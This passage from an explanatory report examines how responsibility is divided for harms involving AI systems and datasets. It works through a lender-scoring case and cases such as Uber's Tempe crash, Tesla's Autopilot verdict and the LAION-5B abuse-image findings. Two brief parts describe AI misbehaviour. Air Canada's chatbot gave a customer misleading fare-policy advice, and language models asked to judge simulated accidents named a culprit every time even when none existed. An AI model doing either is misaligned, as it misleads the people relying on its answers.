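Porter and colleagues try to prevent such confusion by having people fill in the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". A can be an AI system, an individual or an institution. O can be a decision, action or omission by a person or institution, the equivalent output of an AI system, or a consequence such as an injury. "Is responsible for" must be used in one of their four senses: causal, role, liability or moral. In their account, AI systems cannot be liable because no legal system treats them as legal persons, and cannot be morally responsible because they cannot choose to act otherwise.

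Porter and colleagues demonstrate the method with an invented collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one, in which several sailors die. A remote operator sees the danger but loses the connection before she can steer away. The crewless ship switches to its own collision-avoidance system, which fails to identify the other vessel because it is raining heavily and nobody has cleaned the salt off the cameras.

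The analysis starts with causes, including early ones such as the manufacturer's decision that the system was safe to install. It then covers each party's duties, including those of whoever had to maintain the cameras. Liability depends on which of these duties the parties breached and whether the breach led to the deaths. The last step is to assess moral responsibility. The operator could not have sent a steering signal, so her failure to send one is not morally attributable to her. But if she could have raised an alarm and did not, she may be responsible for that.

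The order of the steps reflects which senses Porter and colleagues think others depend on:

| Sense | Necessary for |
|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Liability and moral attributability |
| Role responsibility, where the role carries a legal duty | Liability |
| Role responsibility, where there is a moral duty or standard | Moral accountability |

They also hold that an actor can be morally accountable for an outcome only if the outcome is attributable to that actor. None of these conditions is sufficient on its own.

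The first row has exceptions, such as the employer who has to pay for an employee's wrong. If hiring the employee made the employer a cause of the wrong, then the employee's old school, which nobody would sue, might be a cause too.

Feinberg considered a more radical exception, in which a group is liable even though not every member contributed to the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* illustrates this with people who drive after drinking. All of them are willing to do something likely to cause harm, which could justify holding them all liable, with a further liability for those who actually hurt someone. Most of the group would then be at fault without having injured anyone.

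Porter and colleagues also say that liability arises only once harm has occurred. But the offences in their ship example include having a dangerously unsafe ship, which an owner could presumably commit before any collision. They acknowledge that they left some kinds of liability out of their conditions for simplicity. Their table works well as a guide to negligence, where a claimant has to show a duty, a breach and a resulting harm, but a party that caused nothing may still be liable on other grounds.

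### Dividing the lender case

Three choices together led to the refusal, and each was necessary. The vendor sold records that included the 30 refusals made under the branch's policy, the team set the threshold at 0.70, and the bank chose to act on the scores. Without the 30 refusals, the applicant would have scored about 0.86 and passed. She would also have passed if the threshold had been 0.60. The loan officer is also a cause of the refusal if she could have stopped it; otherwise, she is only a cause of the applicant's hearing about it.

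| Sense | Vendor | Modelling team | Bank | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Sold the records | Chose the score and threshold | Acted on the scores | Let the refusal stand, if she could have stopped it |
| Role responsibility | To describe the records accurately | To test the model and be able to defend the threshold | To assess applicants fairly and give staff workable duties | To pass on decisions and refer doubtful ones |
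| Liability | To the bank, if it broke their contract | Probably through the bank, as employer | To the applicant, if the refusal was unlawful | Probably through the bank, as employer |
| Attributability | If carelessness about accuracy is typical of it | If the shortcut reflects what they care about | If it is committed to saving money at applicants' expense | Unlikely, if she only passed on the refusal |
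| Answerability | For selling records it had not checked | For the design of the model | For using the model | For not referring the case, if she could |
| Accountability | If its staff hid the policy | If they suspected a problem and ignored it | If its managers did not care about fairness | If she saw the unfairness and did not care |
| Institutional accountability | To the bank, under their contract | To the bank's managers | To regulators and courts | To her manager |

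Who is liable depends on the country and the contract. The applicant could not normally sue the vendor for breaking its contract with the bank, because the vendor owes its duties under that contract only to the bank. The bank might have to compensate her and then try to recover the money from the vendor.

Most of the entries for accountability begin with "if" because the facts given do not include what anyone knew or cared about. All four parties could be accountable, or none of them. The entries for answerability are more definite because the vendor, the team and the bank each made a decision. One party's answer does not excuse the others from giving theirs, and the applicant does not need to work out each party's percentage of the responsibility.

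The loan officer is at the greatest risk of unfair blame, since she is the only person the applicant meets. Madeleine Elish calls someone in the officer's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The legal equivalent is a "liability sink", someone a claimant sues because the nearest person is the easiest to sue. Porter and colleagues mention a proposal that, until the law on defective products is updated, hospitals should use only AI tools that present information, not ones that recommend treatments.

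An employee like the loan officer may also prevent failures and get no credit. AIhub argues that front-line workers continually correct automated systems and that others credit the AI with the resulting reliability. If the loan officer quietly refers bad refusals to her manager, the bank's figures will make the model look better than it is, and any bad refusal she misses will look like her mistake.

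Porter and colleagues' criteria for a reasonable role are that its duties be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. If the bank tells the officer to review every refusal but gives her two minutes for each and hides the score, she cannot do what the role requires. The bank is then responsible for designing the role badly, and it would be unfair to blame her for failing in it.

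### Can a bank have character, judgment and regard?

The table treats the bank and the vendor as if they could be responsible in the same senses as the loan officer. Porter and colleagues report that most philosophers think institutions can be moral agents, and assume that an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose book *Group Agency* (2011) they cite, argue that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members.

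Suppose the bank's three directors agree to use the model only if it is accurate enough, fair enough and cheap enough, and to decide by majority vote whether it meets each condition.

| | Accurate enough? | Fair enough? | Cheap enough? | Should we use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
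| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority answers yes to each of the three questions, so under the agreed procedure the bank uses the model. Yet every director thinks it should not. If the applicant asks for the bank's reasons, a spokesperson can say that the model was accurate, fair and cheap enough, but no director believes all three.

This is a good reason to think that a company can make judgments of its own. A company can also consider reasons against a plan, record them and reverse its decision, which comes close to what Shoemaker requires for answerability. Someone who agrees with Porter and colleagues can reply that the directors' votes and their procedure fully explain the result. In one of Feinberg's arrangements, a group's responsibility is likewise just the sum of its members' responsibility. But even if each director answers for how she voted and for accepting the procedure,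 the applicant still needs a defence of the decision as a whole, which only a person speaking for the bank can give.

Character is harder to attribute to a bank, because in Shoemaker's theory it includes both commitments and cares. A bank can have commitments, in the form of policies and priorities that outlast the people who wrote them. But cares are emotional, and a bank has no emotions apart from those of its staff. We can still call a bank ruthless, but only because of its commitments.

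Shoemaker thinks regard requires empathy, which makes it the hardest of the three to find in a company. A bank can set up a complaints office to make sure applicants' interests count, but it cannot imagine a refusal from an applicant's point of view. On his theory, a bank would then be answerable for its decisions, which might also be attributable to it, but it would not be accountable for them. Many people who are angry at companies would find this hard to accept, though their anger may still fit the managers who ignored them, even if they do not know the managers' names. A regulator can still question or fine the bank, because institutional accountability does not depend on whether the bank can feel anything.

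### What an audit trail can establish

A forum needs evidence before it can judge anyone. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a definition by Olsen that distinguishes three tasks: establishing facts and causes, applying standards to conduct, and imposing sanctions. Several proposals for tamper-proof records of what AI agents do appeared in 2026. Such records mainly help to establish facts and causes.

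*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for teams of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Each member signs every message it sends and lists the earlier messages it acted on. The system seals these messages in a record that nobody can alter without being detected. After an accident, it rules out any command with no chain of effects leading to the harm. It then reruns the events with some of the remaining commands removed, to see whether the harm would still have happened.

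Each participant gets a score for its causal contribution, which is 1 divided by the number of messages the test has to change or hold fixed. If two commands were each enough to cause an injury, the test has to remove both to prevent it, so each sender scores 1/2. Someone who failed to send a required stop command can also get a score. The scores are not shares of responsibility and need not add up to 1.

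Audita identified no culprit in any of 300 simulated accidents that had none. Language models asked to judge the same accidents named someone every time, although the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE". But when Du and Chen moved 31% of the team's coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita could not detect some of the responsibility. They have tested it only on simulated accidents and on language models solving mathematics problems.

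Audita also reports whether a participant breached a duty, but someone must register the duties first. When Du and Chen kept the facts of each incident the same and changed only the registered standard, the verdict on who was culpable flipped in 69.8% of cases. They therefore offer the system's findings as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, and do not claim to divide legal liability.

If the bank kept such a record, an investigator could confirm who set the threshold and who passed on the refusal. If the only registered duty was to refuse anyone below 0.70, nobody breached it, but if there was a duty to check each applicant's own finances, somebody breached that. The record would not establish which of these duties the bank ought to have had. Nobody wrote down the branch's policy, so an investigator would find the 30 refusals but no explanation for them.

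## Who is responsible for a dataset?

We cannot use an audit trail to explain decisions that people made before it began. In the lender case, the branch's staff may never have met the vendor or the bank's team, and had no reason to think that they were producing training data. People who make a dataset often do not know who will use it or what for, so we have to work out responsibility for the data separately from responsibility for the model.

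In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020) compare datasets to infrastructure, which people rely on but rarely notice until it breaks. Researchers compete to build the best model for a shared dataset, so they describe their models carefully and take the data for granted. Work on data earns little credit, which leads to poor documentation, and poor documentation makes that work seem even less important. Hutchinson and colleagues add that data can become a scapegoat, as Nissenbaum said of computers. A developer who blames an unfair model on "the data" leaves out the people who chose and prepared it.

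### Choices at each stage

The table shows who usually makes the main choices about a dataset, and which senses of responsibility those choices engage most directly.

| Stage | Who usually chooses | What they choose | Main senses of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Whoever commissions the data | What the data should measure, and for which uses | Answerability |
| Collection | Collectors and their funders | Sources, quantity and whether to ask for consent | Answerability; accountability to the people recorded |
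| Labelling | Authors of the guidelines, and labellers | What each label means and which cases it fits | Answerability for the guidelines; role responsibility for applying them |
| Release | Creators and their lawyers | Who may have the data, and on what terms | Role responsibility; liability |
| Reuse | Developers of new models | Whether the data suit the new purpose | Answerability |
| Retirement | Creators, hosts and users | When to stop using the data, and whom to tell | Role responsibility |

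Hutchinson and colleagues want people to specify what data they need before they collect any, and to ask whether data will solve their problem at all. They warn that people may instead adjust their requirements to fit a dataset that already exists. The bank's team may have done this when it bought records of who had been given a loan, although it wanted to know who would repay one.

People who collect data work with limited time and money. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 people who created well-known datasets. One had wanted equal numbers of men and women in recordings of furniture assembly, but kept a mostly male sample because the team did not want to throw away data already collected. This is an "instead of" reason because it explains why the team kept the sample instead of balancing it, and other people can judge whether it was good enough.

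Dataset creators sometimes try to avoid judging what content to exclude. The team behind C4, a large collection of web text, filtered out pages using a public list of obscene words. One member told Orr and Crawford that changing the list would have meant "putting our own beliefs about what is and isn't bad" into the dataset. The filter disproportionately removed health information for LGBTQI+ people and text in marginalised English dialects. The team can still be asked to justify its choice to use someone else's list.

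Responsibility for labelling is harder to assign in the lender case because the branch's staff were deciding loans, and their refusals became labels only when the bank's team used them to measure risk. The staff have to answer for the policy against the district, and the team has to answer for treating refusals as a measure of risk. The same problem arises in policing, where developers may treat arrests as a record of crimes, although arrests also reflect whom the police chose to arrest.

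When it came to release, the creators Orr and Crawford interviewed mostly saw accountability as a matter for their lawyers or the people who used their data. A member of the C4 team recalled that none of the nine people on the wider project was "the dataset person". The creators have a point about users, who decide what to do with the data and may be in a country with different laws. A creator of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, said there was no practical way to enforce its terms of use. But creators still control whether to release the data and what to tell users about it, as some of those interviewed accepted.

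Khan and Hanna (2022), in *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development*, identify whom a dataset may harm at each stage of its development, and use this to identify legal issues. In the lender case, the people at risk during collection are the past applicants whose records the vendor sold. Once the bank uses the records, new applicants who do not appear in them are also at risk. The refused applicant could not have protected herself by withholding consent, because the data were about other people.

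### Documents and owners

Hutchinson and colleagues propose that every dataset have five documents, each with a named owner: a statement of requirements, a design, a diary of how the team carried out the design, a report on tests, and a plan for maintenance. The diary is most useful for explaining *why* people did things, because computer logs often record only what they did. Testers should treat a dataset as "guilty until proven innocent" and look for harms that its makers did not foresee.

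They use Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility, and think that dataset makers can record both their judgments (answerability) and their regard for others (accountability). They say little about character, beyond asking whether a person or institution has a history of trustworthy work. Documents suit answerability well, because a design document that lists the rejected alternatives also gives reasons for rejecting them. Documents are weaker evidence of regard, because minutes of a consultation can show that the makers met the people affected, but not that they took those people's interests seriously.

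In a better-known proposal, *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues recommend that each dataset come with a single document, a datasheet like those supplied with electronic components. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), it contains more than fifty questions, on matters such as the dataset's purpose, contents, collection and suitable uses. Gebru and colleagues admit that nobody can foresee every use of a dataset, and that finding a bias often requires demographic information that the dataset's makers do not have.

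In a datasheet, the vendor could have said that the records show the branch's decisions and not whether borrowers repaid, which would have given the bank's team a reason to question the records. The vendor could not have reported an unwritten policy that it did not know about. People can also write a datasheet years after the data were collected. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* did this for three popular datasets, including German Credit, but found the method too laborious for documenting a large number of datasets.

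Many documentation tools now exist, but few people use them consistently. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on such tools and describes their adoption as stagnant. Designers often based the tools on their own needs and left individual employees to do the extra work without support from their organisations. The review cites a study of Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models, which found that most of its datasets lacked a completed description, though the most popular ones generally had one. Descriptions said much more about the structure of the data than about social or ethical concerns. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset without a datasheet. Someone would then have to fill in the datasheet, but they will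 not do it well without time to investigate where the data came from.

### Datasets that stay in use after withdrawal

Creators sometimes withdraw a dataset when critics object to it. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) examined 14 datasets about people that were widely used or prominently criticised, and found that 11 were no longer publicly available. Withdrawal does not remove the copies others have already made.

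Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied what happened to two datasets withdrawn in 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of faces, and DukeMTMC was made from videos of people on Duke University's campus. The researchers checked about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it. In that sample alone, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times, and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. Both figures are lower bounds, because the researchers could not find every derivative.

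The creators had not clearly told people to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's rules on research involving people, but the apology did not appear in official channels, and the dataset's web page stopped working. A researcher who found a copy in 2020 might not have known that anything was wrong. Whether that excuses her depends on how easily she could have found out, and the creators' silence made finding out harder.

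Derivatives also separate data from its terms of use. Microsoft had allowed MS-Celeb-1M to be used only for non-commercial research, but only 3 of 21 online repositories offering models trained on it kept that restriction. Someone who downloads such a model may never see the original terms. Similarly, if the vendor withdrew its loan records, the bank's model would still score the district at 0.60.

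Peng and colleagues base their recommendations on "separating blame from responsibility". A conference committee is not to blame for a dataset that someone else collected without consent, but it can require authors to check whether the data they used has been withdrawn. In this report's terms, the committee would be accepting a role responsibility. The researchers also recommend that creators look after a dataset for as long as people use it, for instance by revising its terms or deciding who may have access. Creators told them that this would add to work that already earns little credit. The researchers accept this and suggest that conferences reward such work more.

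Ananny, Corry and colleagues have since found that there was no standard way to record and announce that a dataset is retired, and proposed one in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*. An announcement affects only people willing to act on it. Hutchinson and colleagues conclude that creators should tightly control the sharing of any dataset that people may later need to contest, since nobody can delete every copy after its release. However, if creators destroy all the copies they can find, researchers may be unable to study data that shaped systems still in use.

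### Which record caused the refusal?

Even with all the records available, it can be hard to tell which of them led to a particular result. In the lender case, the district has 60 approvals and 40 refusals, and the applicant passes if the district's approval rate is at least 0.70.

| Refusals removed | Approval rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60/100 = 0.60 | Refused |
| 1 | 60/99 ≈ 0.606 | Refused |
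| 14 | 60/86 ≈ 0.698 | Refused |
| 15 | 60/85 ≈ 0.706 | Passed |
| The 30 made under the branch's policy | 60/70 ≈ 0.857 | Passed |

No single record decides the outcome, so a member of the branch's staff who refused one person under the policy could truthfully say that the applicant would have failed anyway. The refusal can still count as a cause under the legal test that Porter and colleagues use, which requires only that it be necessary to some set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Sixty approvals and any 26 of the refusals are enough to put the rate below 0.70, and without one of those 26 it would be above 0.70. Each of the 40 refusals therefore counts as a cause, including the 10 that had nothing to do with the policy.

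The bank's team chose to treat refusals as evidence of risk, and that choice mattered more than any record. Suppose that 54 of the 60 people the branch approved repaid their loans. If the team had scored the district by its repayment rate, the score would have been 54/60, or 0.90, and the applicant would have passed without anyone deleting a record. That score also has a weakness, because nobody knows whether the 40 people the branch refused would have repaid. But it at least measures repayment, and it is fair to ask the team why it used approvals instead.

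### Influence functions

Anyone can delete one of 100 records and recalculate a rate. Developers cannot retrain a large language model once for every piece of text in its training data, so researchers use influence functions to estimate what would happen if they did. The method comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as:

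I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the output that someone wants to trace. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is about an example. The gradient, ∇L, describes how the loss responds to small changes in each of the model's adjustable numbers. H, called the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the final values of those numbers, and the formula uses its inverse, H⁻¹, to work out how far they would move. Read from right to left, the formula estimates how the model would change if z counted slightly less in training, and then how that change would affect its loss on z′. A positive score means the model would do worse on z′ without z.

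The bank's model has only one adjustable number for the district, its approval rate, so we can do the first part of the calculation by hand. We count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and define the loss as half the squared difference between the record and the rate. For a refusal, the gradient is 0.60 and the curvature is 1. Dividing 0.60 by the 100 records gives 0.006, so the estimated rate without that refusal is 0.606, which matches the table. Adding up the estimates for the 30 policy refusals gives a change of 0.18 and a rate of 0.78, but the true rate without them is about 0.857. The estimate is too low because each refusal removed increases the effect of removing the next.

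The formula assumes that training has brought the loss to a minimum, but developers rarely train neural networks that far. The Hessian of a large language model is also too big to invert, so researchers have to approximate it. Even retraining the model without one example may not show that example's effect, because chance differences between training runs can hide it.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find relevant text. They trained small language models with and without sentences that had a particular feature, and selected test questions that only the model trained on all the data got right. For each question, they checked the ten training examples with the highest influence scores. In their largest model, up to 86% of these examples had the relevant feature when it was a construction like "There are few cars". The figure was at most 30% for reflexives, as in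 "The boy hurt himself", although a simple keyword search found reflexives every time. For facts about the world, it was at most 35%.

These figures understate how useful the results were, because an example without the exact feature can still be relevant. A model might learn something about "The boy hurt himself" from "The boy hurt his knee". The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, and earlier work suggests that influence functions find more abstract similarities in larger models. But confirming the results by retraining takes a lot of computing, even on a research scale. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) needed about 5,700 GPU hours to check its results. Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a dishonest person could choose whichever method supports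 their claim about where an output came from.

Even a perfectly accurate score would not show who was at fault. In the bank's model, all 40 refusals have the same influence because the calculation uses only the label, not the reason for it. A refusal under the branch's policy counts the same as a refusal because the applicant could not afford the loan. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to "unwarranted blame", but correct scores could too, if people read them as measures of fault. An investigator also needs to know why the branch refused people, what the vendor knew about it, and whether the bank's team should have asked.

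### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of about 5.8 billion online images with their captions, which developers have used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION, the organisation behind it, published links to the images, not the images. The dataset's creators wanted researchers outside the large companies to be able to study large models. When Orr and Crawford interviewed two of them in 2022, Schuhmann acknowledged that a bigger dataset was more likely to include "garbage data", and Jitsev described datasets as only ever "good enough".

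In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a report from the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, showed that the index included images of child sexual abuse, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, there were 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside checks confirmed 1,008. That is about one suspected instance for every 1.8 million images. Fortune (2023) reported that anti-abuse researchers had until recently thought that image generators produced such pictures only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children.

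LAION withdrew the dataset and an earlier one, LAION-400M, just before the report came out. It said the withdrawal was temporary, "to ensure they are safe before republishing them". The observatory worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other charities to report the original links to law enforcement.

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, in two editions called Research and Research-Safe. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that LAION had removed 2,236 links after checking the dataset against lists of known material. Such a check can find only material that someone has already identified, and LAION claimed only to have removed *known* links.

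The people who abused the children and shared the images are most to blame. LAION is causally responsible for including the links in an index that developers used for training, and it is answerable for publishing the index. It chose to publish a collection of 5.8 billion images, too many for anyone to inspect one by one. Its creators could have foreseen that a collection of that size would include some illegal images, even if they could not have known which ones. Whether they deserve blame depends on what precautions they took and what others were available. By 2024, at least, they could check the links against lists.

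The companies that trained models on LAION-5B had to decide separately whether data gathered for research were suitable for a commercial product. Thiel told Fortune that companies had effectively rushed many such products to market. Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on the old version. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, an EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers selling and using such systems, so it does not settle what the creators of a dataset should have checked.

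### EU duties on training data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also consider where the data came from, examine them for biases, and state what they assume the data measure. The bank's team would therefore have to say that it was treating past refusals as evidence of risk, which would make the weakest step in its reasoning easier to notice.

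These duties do not apply to the bank yet. Cuatrecasas reports that the July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also widened the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias. This should help with one of the problems Gebru and colleagues raised, that developers often lack the demographic information they need to find a bias.

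Developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content. ComplexDiscovery reports that the amendments did not delay oversight of these models, and that the EU's AI Office was due to take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026. A summary that names the main datasets could help researchers find out who still uses a dataset its creators have withdrawn. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues describe a similar law in California, which requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data when they release a model. Neither rule would help the refused applicant, because the bank's model is neither general-purpose nor generative.

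Article 10 places its duties on the developer of the system, which in the lender case is the bank. The vendor only sells records. To meet those duties, the bank would have to ask the vendor how the branch made its decisions, and it would be in a stronger position if their contract required the vendor to find out.

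## How have courts and inquiries assigned responsibility in real cases?

The loan officer in the lender case risks taking the blame for a model she did not build. Madeleine Elish, who studied real accidents, calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but Elish argued that when a complicated automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over what happened may take more of the blame than they deserve, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Much of the discussion afterwards was about their errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height.

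### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. They therefore could not have told a parent the reason for the check.

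The model influenced whom officials investigated, but officials and judges made the consequences so severe. Officials interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefits over a small mistake, such as a missing signature, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until 2019. An anti-fraud team also stopped payments to about 300 families because of the childminding agency they used, not because of the model's scores. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and many fell deep into debt.

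In December 2020, a parliamentary committee that had questioned ministers and officials under oath published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised ministers, tax officials, parliament itself and the administrative courts. The government resigned the next month, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and the state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation.

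This was institutional accountability in Bovens's sense, because parliament could demand explanations and impose consequences. Dutch ministers answer to parliament for what their departments do, whether or not they knew about it, and the whole cabinet resigned, including ministers whose departments had nothing to do with benefits. By resigning, the ministers acknowledged a failure of role responsibility, but this does not show that each of them had disregarded the parents.

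The parents got poor answers, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The strongest evidence on accountability is a memo from March 2017, in which a lawyer at the tax authority advised that the authority had treated the 300 families wrongly and should compensate them. The authority did not follow her advice for years. Anger is more likely to fit a person who read that memo and ignored it than an official who checked a high-scoring file without knowing why it had scored highly, but the resignation did not distinguish between them.

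Elish's term does not fit this case well, because the blame fell on ministers rather than on the officials who handled the files. While the affair lasted, the parents bore the blame, but they did not operate the system.

### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the history of her movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It had also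 disabled the Volvo car's built-in emergency braking in self-driving mode.

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had the job of watching the road and taking over if necessary. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that she failed to do so because her phone had distracted her. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing the risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of staff in each car from two to one.

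The NTSB looks for causes in order to prevent accidents, and does not assign blame or liability. Prosecutors must decide whom to charge. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

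Vasquez fits only part of Elish's description. She had a steering wheel and a brake, and her job was to use them. If she was looking at her phone while supervising a car that could kill someone, she showed too little regard for people on the road, and anger at her is fitting. But she had no control over the one-second delay, the disabled brakes or the decision to have her work alone. Nobody else faced charges, so she may have taken more than her share of the blame even if she was at fault.

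The NTSB's findings about Uber also bear on attributability. The NTSB traced the company's failings to an "inadequate safety culture", meaning the priorities that guided its staff. If a company can have commitments, this is a criticism of Uber's. The prosecutors' decision does not refute that criticism, since a company can have bad priorities without committing a crime.

### The verdict against Tesla

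A Florida jury held both the driver and Tesla responsible for a fatal crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was solely at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had let people use it on roads it was not designed for.

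In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), $19.5 million of Tesla's share was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

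The percentages determine how much each party pays. On Kiener's account, McGee and Tesla would each be answerable for the whole crash, despite Tesla's one-third share, since each contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against it.

The punitive damages come closer to a moral judgment. Florida law allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which it defines as conduct so careless that it shows "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives, safety or rights. That is close to what Shoemaker means by poor regard. A jury would therefore have to blame Tesla in this way to properly award punitive damages, but not to order it to compensate the victims.

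This part of the verdict is also among the most disputed. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence more than supported it, and Tesla appealed. WLF, a legal advocacy group, argues in *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three states' attorneys general want the appeals court to throw out the whole judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million if the limit is based on Tesla's own share of the compensation. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports Tesla, objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Its page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla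 Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

McGee is not a good example of a moral crumple zone because he had a great deal of control. He was pressing the accelerator and not looking at the road. The jury assigned him most of the responsibility but also found Tesla at fault. He would have been closer to Elish's description if the jury had accepted that a driver's failure to supervise the system clears its maker of responsibility.

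### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued their ticket. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the reply linked to the correct policy.

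In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, mostly sided with Moffatt. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this argument remarkable. He took it to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The airline's argument would also have let it disown what its human staff told customers, so it was not really about AI.

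Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for flights that should have cost $979.48, so Rivers awarded the difference of $650.88, plus interest and fees. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires fault. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He did not have to find that anyone at the airline had been indifferent to Moffatt, or work out how the chatbot produced its answer. Air Canada disclosed nothing about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used machine learning.

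Much of the ruling concerns the airline's failure to justify itself when asked, which was part of why it lost. The airline did not explain why customers should trust one page of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one part against another. It also relied on the terms of its contract without submitting them.

Nobody in this case was a moral crumple zone. The airline tried to shift responsibility to a chatbot, which can't be to blame, and to a customer, whom it expected to check the chatbot's answer. Its attempt to blame the chatbot is an example of the scapegoating of computers that Nissenbaum described, and it failed.

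### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian officials say more than 175 people died.

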